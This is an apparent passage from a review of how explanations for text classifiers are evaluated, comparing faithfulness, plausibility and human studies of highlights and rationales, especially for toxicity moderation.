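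Deleting the highlighted words would expose the imagined system, because removing random words should lower the classifier's confidence no more than a random baseline does. Participants in a preference study limited to correct predictions would never see the punctuation.

### The case for asking users

Strout and colleagues argue that users should evaluate machine explanations directly, because the explanations are meant to help them. They accept that comparing highlights with human gold rationales can be somewhat useful, but point out that a machine's explanation can differ from a person's and still justify the decision well. They consider human evaluation necessary, and say that researchers often avoid it because it takes time and trouble.

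Both groups therefore distrust gold rationales, but for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg object that a highlight can match the annotators' marks and still be false about the model. Strout and colleagues object that some good highlights don't match those marks. The two groups disagree about whether an explanation must be true of the model, and no experiment will settle that, because the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

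The argument from usefulness also has a gap. If explanations exist to help users, the natural test is whether users are better off with them, and users may not be able to tell. Asking people which highlight better supports a decision measures how persuasive the highlights are. Strout and colleagues come close to this problem when they ask whether a system should offer the best support for its decision or an explanation that casts doubt on it. The second kind may be less persuasive but more helpful.

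For debugging, Jacovi and Goldberg have a much stronger case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of SHAP highlights on harmful-content classifiers, shows how easily expecting sensible-looking reasons can mislead a researcher. In harmless comments that the classifier had flagged, SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term. *Beyond Accuracy* counts this as a weakness of SHAP. But if the classifier did react to that one word, SHAP was right and the classifier is at fault, which is what a developer wants to find out. Judges asked to pick the better explanation might also reject the highlight because it doesn't look like a sensible reason.

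The example of moderation supports Strout and colleagues' view, at least where moderators judge each post themselves and only need help finding the offensive part. Even then, the moderators' speed and accuracy are better evidence of an explanation's quality than their preferences.

Human preference is a partial measure of how well an explanation serves a user who is appealing a removal. If software alone removed the post, the user needs to know what the software responded to, and a persuasive but false highlight would lead them to argue against a reason that played no part in the removal. If a moderator made the final decision, the moderator's reasons matter more than the classifier's. In both cases, only users can judge whether the notice is clear.

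### Can people spot an unfaithful explanation?

For the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (LUT University, Finland), Aziz (2026) asked eight people to evaluate 100 hate speech classifications, each in four versions: BERT's output alone, an explanation written by GPT, one GPT wrote given BERT's label, and one it wrote given both the label and SHAP scores. They rated each version's plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, for a total of 9,600 ratings.

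Participants' faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with Aziz's measure of true faithfulness (below 0.03). Adding SHAP scores raised the ratings slightly, by about 0.17 points, but participants got no better at telling which explanations were faithful.

This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg less directly than it seems to, because the thesis breaks one of their guidelines. Aziz defined true faithfulness by the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked, so an explanation that correctly named the word behind BERT's decision would count as unfaithful if the annotators had left that word unmarked. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that people's ratings of faithfulness were almost unrelated to overlap with the marked words, but it can't show whether the ratings were related to how BERT made its decisions.

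When BERT's classification was wrong, participants' trust was still 96–98% of what it was when the classification was right. This result, also from the thesis, doesn't depend on the marks. There were only eight participants, but fluent explanations evidently did little to make them cautious.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) tests explanations with a task instead of asking for ratings. Participants edited texts to lower a classifier's confidence, first in a training phase with highlights and then in a test phase without them. For a simple linear classifier, people who had seen its word weights during training did better in the test than people who had seen no explanation. For a BERT classifier, popular methods of highlighting individual texts made no difference, but showing people the overall word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help.

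The imagined punctuation system would fail this test because the highlights are hidden when people make their edits, and success depends on how the classifier reacts to those edits. Performance without the highlights is therefore much better evidence of faithfulness than performance with them in view. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the BERT highlights may have been unfaithful, or they may have been accurate about each text without people learning anything from them that they could apply to the next.

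### How readers distort highlights

Even a perfectly faithful highlight can mislead a reader. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in varying strengths of red. The shading supposedly showed which words had mattered to a sentiment classifier, but it was random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. If they had read the shading as intended, nothing else about the word should have affected the rating.

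Shading had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly understand the highlights. But other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones with the same shading.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings crept upwards over the course of the session.

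Although the question was about the model, some participants openly answered with their own view of what was important in the text. One gave a shaded full stop only 3 out of 7 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. That reasoning is sensible only as a guess about how people read.

A repeat of the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. It also found that words in capitals seemed more important to participants. Word length again had an effect in a third study, which used integrated gradients instead of random scores, but showing the scores as bars instead of shading removed that effect.

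Neighbouring words can also change how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) analysed 100 people's ratings of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random shading, a word's rating moved towards the shading of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If the words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's shading, so a pale word looked paler beside a dark one. With shading based on SHAP, neighbours still affected ratings, but the direction of the effects was different. The researchers present the study as proof that such distortions exist, but do not claim that they take the same form everywhere.

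None of these experiments used toxic posts, which are full of emotionally charged words and capitals. If a faithful method gave "idiot" and "mayor" the same shade, readers would probably think "idiot" had mattered more. In a preference study, even judges who wanted to know the reasons for a classifier's decision would then have trouble seeing that it relied on "mayor". Showing a plain list of words avoids the effects of shading and neighbouring words, but readers would probably still give insults too much weight.

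### Guessing what the model predicted

A preference has no right answer. Other human tests do, which makes it possible to say that people were wrong:

| Test | What people decide | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference study | Which explanation is better | None |
| Forward simulation | What the model predicted | The model's output |
| Model choice | Which of two models is more reasonable | The model that does better on test data |
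| Highlight alone | Which class the text belongs to | The predicted or the true label |
| Real task | For example, whether a post breaks the rules | The true label |

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) ran a forward simulation experiment. A small neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup messages as coming from a forum on Christianity or one on atheism. Crowdworkers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's prediction. Five people judged each explanation, for a total of 15,300 judgements.

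| Source of the highlights | Correct guesses, newsgroups | Correct guesses, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| LIME with 500 samples | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Gradients | 79.0% | 85.1% |

Nguyen included many texts that the network had misclassified and told the workers that it made mistakes, because otherwise they could have guessed its answers well by reading the text and ignoring the highlights. On one group of correctly classified newsgroup messages, workers guessed correctly 66% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 65% with words chosen by deletion. The methods differed much more on misclassified texts. When the network had mistaken a positive review for a negative one, workers shown random highlights guessed its answer only 36% of the time, since most of them went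 by what the review said. With gradient highlights, they guessed it 73% of the time.

Scores on the test also fall when explanations are made worse. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten gradient words with random ones, the share of correct guesses about accurately classified positive reviews fell from 94% to 74%.

Nguyen then compared people's guesses with two automatic scores. One is the average fall in the network's confidence as a program deletes the top ten words in order. The other is the share of words the program must delete before the predicted label changes. On film reviews, the correlation between the fall in confidence and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the network was right and which label it predicted. It was highest when the network was wrong. On newsgroups, the correlation ranged from −0.16 to 0.34.

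Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, which seems generous. In a statistical model that also accounted for the network's confidence and the type of prediction, the automatic scores left more than 80% of the variation in workers' accuracy on reviews unexplained. Part of this is noise, because with five workers per explanation, the share of correct guesses can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. The automatic scores matched workers' accuracy much better when whole methods were compared. On both measures, random words came last by a wide margin, and LIME with 500 samples came below the stronger methods on reviews.

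Some disagreements about single texts show that forward simulation can miss an explanation's accuracy. For one review that the network wrongly called positive, the top words included "quentin" and "clint", names that the network had learned to associate with praise. Most workers guessed "negative". The highlight seems to have been accurate, but nobody could have made sense of it without access to the training data.

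A false highlight can also pass a forward simulation test. Suppose a classifier flags the comment about the mayor because of the word "mayor", but a separate highlighter shades "idiot". People will correctly guess that the classifier called the comment toxic. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among existing tests of faithfulness, on the assumption that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's. But an explanation can lead to the same decision without giving the model's reasons.

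### Choosing the better model

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran three human tests on the same explanation methods, so their results can show whether an explanation that is good for one purpose is also good for another. Crowdworkers were the judges for Amazon product reviews, and students and graduates who knew the subjects were the judges for abstracts of scientific papers. Each test used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified.

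Their first test is close to a preference study. People saw the highlights of two CNNs that had given a text the same label and chose the more reasonable model. Unlike in a preference study, one model was known to be better. On reviews, its F1 was 0.90, against 0.81 for a model that the researchers had stopped training early. On abstracts, the F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.85.

In the second test, people saw only three highlighted fragments of a text that the model had classified with high confidence, and guessed the class. The third test used predictions made with low confidence. People saw the prediction, the model's confidence and the evidence for and against the prediction, again without the full text, and guessed the true class. A confident correct answer earned 1 point and a hesitant one 0.5, and wrong answers lost the same amounts. Random guessing averages zero when there are two classes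 and less than zero for the abstracts, which have three.

| Explanation method | Choose the better model (reviews / abstracts) | Guess the class (reviews / abstracts) | Resolve an unsure prediction (reviews / abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
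| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |

Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find influential phrases, and LRP traces the output back through the network's layers.

Crowdworkers could not identify the better of two review classifiers by comparing highlighted words. The best explanation method scored 0.07, not significantly better than random words, and the workers barely agreed with one another (a kappa of about 0.06). Specialists did somewhat better on abstracts, where phrases selected by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 0.24 when both models classified the text correctly, but −0.01 when both were wrong. When two explanations were of similar quality, people tended to favour the one with more highlighted text.

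People do not necessarily prefer the explanations of the better model, so a preference study could mislead someone choosing a toxicity classifier. They may find it easier to pick the better model's explanations when the comments are toxic, since an insult is easier to recognise than the decisive phrase in a mixed product review. The annotators in the ToxCCIn study did favour the more accurate classifier.

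LIME was the best method for showing people which class the model had chosen, and it did almost as well when the model was wrong (0.64 on both datasets) as when it was right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wanted this from the test, since a developer can learn from a clear account of a mistake. But a user who takes the highlighted words as a justification could be persuaded that the mistake is correct. When people had to work out the true class of an uncertain text, LIME was no better than highlighting random words. People mostly went along with the model whatever the method, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Moderators would at least be able to read the post itself.

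### Labelling a text from the highlight alone

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) also had people label texts from highlights alone, but used highlights that are faithful in at least one respect. Their system, FRESH, selects a snippet of the text and passes only that snippet to a separate classifier, so the snippet contains everything the classifier used. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the system chose the snippet or how the classifier used it.

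Three people labelled each of 100 film reviews from the snippets, and did the same for 100 reading-comprehension items, where they had to say whether an answer was true. Accuracy is for the majority label:

| Snippet | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, one continuous passage | 92% | 69% |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| Random continuous passage | 84% | 65% |
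| Random scattered words | 65% | 58% |

FRESH's faithfulness guarantee is the same in every row where it appears, but people's accuracy ranges from 65% to 92%. Jain and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can occur together but don't have to.

The random passages make the 92% look less impressive. Reviews averaged 728 tokens and the snippets covered about 30% of the text, so a random passage was more than 200 tokens long and would usually contain an opinion or two.

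People's impressions of a snippet could also differ from what they learned from it. For continuous passages from film reviews, an older system scored 4.17 out of 5 for readability, above both FRESH (3.88) and the human rationales (3.82), but people labelled the reviews less accurately with its passages, at 88%. Ranking the passages by readability alone would therefore have put the older system first, even though its passages were less useful for labelling.

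### Do explanations improve decisions about toxicity?

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights on a task close to moderation. Participants predicted whether most people would consider a social media post toxic, with advice from an unreliable classifier. Highlighting the words behind the advice had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how often they agreed with the classifier. It somewhat changed the kinds of mistakes they made and reduced the mental effort of the task.

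Less effort is a real benefit for someone who reviews abuse all day. It may also be why people like highlights that don't make them more accurate. Researchers could not tell from a preference study whether highlights reduce effort or improve accuracy.

In the Snapchat trial by Calabrese and colleagues, there was a similar gap between liking and benefit: far more moderators preferred the tagged spans than became measurably faster with them. At least 12 of the 16 who did not become faster still preferred the spans. Of those 16, 13 showed no significant change in speed and 3 were slower. The 3 who slowed down had all started the experiment with the tagged posts, which were unlike the posts they usually reviewed, so unfamiliarity may explain their results better than the tags do.

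Moderators said they used the explanations they preferred. In the survey, 60% reported consistently taking the tagged spans into account, compared with 8% for the general rule. Their accuracy did not change significantly on posts with deliberately wrong explanations. This is reassuring about experienced moderators, but 80% of the explanations in the trial were correct. Moderators might react very differently to explanations from the best model then available, whose F1 was only about 53%.

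*BiasX* (2023) found that people judged posts more accurately when they were given explanations, written in sentences, of the prejudice a post implied. More than 450 participants judged posts of varying difficulty in one of four conditions: no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, an explanation written by experts, or one written by GPT-3.5. The explanations helped people recognise hard, subtly toxic posts. Their quality mattered, because GPT-3.5 sometimes missed the veiled prejudice, and its explanation could then be useless or even counterproductive.

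One reading of these three experiments is that people gain more from being told what is wrong with the words than from only having them pointed out. The Snapchat tags named the target and the type of attack, and the explanations in *BiasX* spelled out the insinuation, while plain highlights left readers to work out why a word mattered. Readers can notice "idiot" without help, and shading a few ordinary words may not help them with a post that is hostile without using an insult. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including who took part and whether people or a model produced the explanations.

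### Similarity to a human explanation and usefulness

If explanations that resemble human ones were reliably more helpful, measuring overlap would be an easier substitute for all these experiments. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea for explanations written in sentences. People answered a question, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, then answered again after seeing a language model's explanation. Five people judged each item, and the researchers took the majority answer.

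The researchers called an explanation useful if people answered incorrectly before reading it and correctly afterward, and not useful if they answered incorrectly afterward. If people were correct both times, the researchers drew no conclusion. On one set of questions, only 18% of explanations were useful and 35% were not. On the other, only 15% were useful and 55% were not.

An explanation's similarity to a human-written one was almost unrelated to whether it was useful, with associations of 0.041 and 0.055 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Whether the model had answered the question correctly was also almost unrelated to usefulness, at about 0.036 and 0.022. The most accurate of the three models produced the largest share of explanations that were not useful.

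The definition of usefulness may have lowered these figures. The same explanation counts as useful if readers didn't know the answer beforehand and as inconclusive if they did, so the result depends partly on readers' prior knowledge, which no measure of the text could predict. The questions also tested general knowledge, where an explanation helps by supplying a missing fact, while a highlight can only mark what is already in the post. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that resemblance means usefulness, but it doesn't show how weak the link is for toxic spans.

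Joshi and colleagues then looked for a better automatic measure. They found that useful explanations also helped people answer related questions, such as a rephrased version or one whose answer was reversed. They based a score on whether an explanation helps a language model answer such questions. Training a model to do well on this score produced 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones. These gains are small for a score designed to measure usefulness.

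Later work on hate speech has moved in the same direction but has not settled the question. Muscato and colleagues cite calls to evaluate what users can do with an explanation as well as how good it is, though their main comparison relies on automatic scores. Aziz's thesis, which comes closest to a test on hateful posts, compares people's judgements of explanations with annotators' marks and finds no relation. However, its participants only rated the explanations, so the thesis does not show whether explanations that matched the marks would have helped anyone make a better decision.
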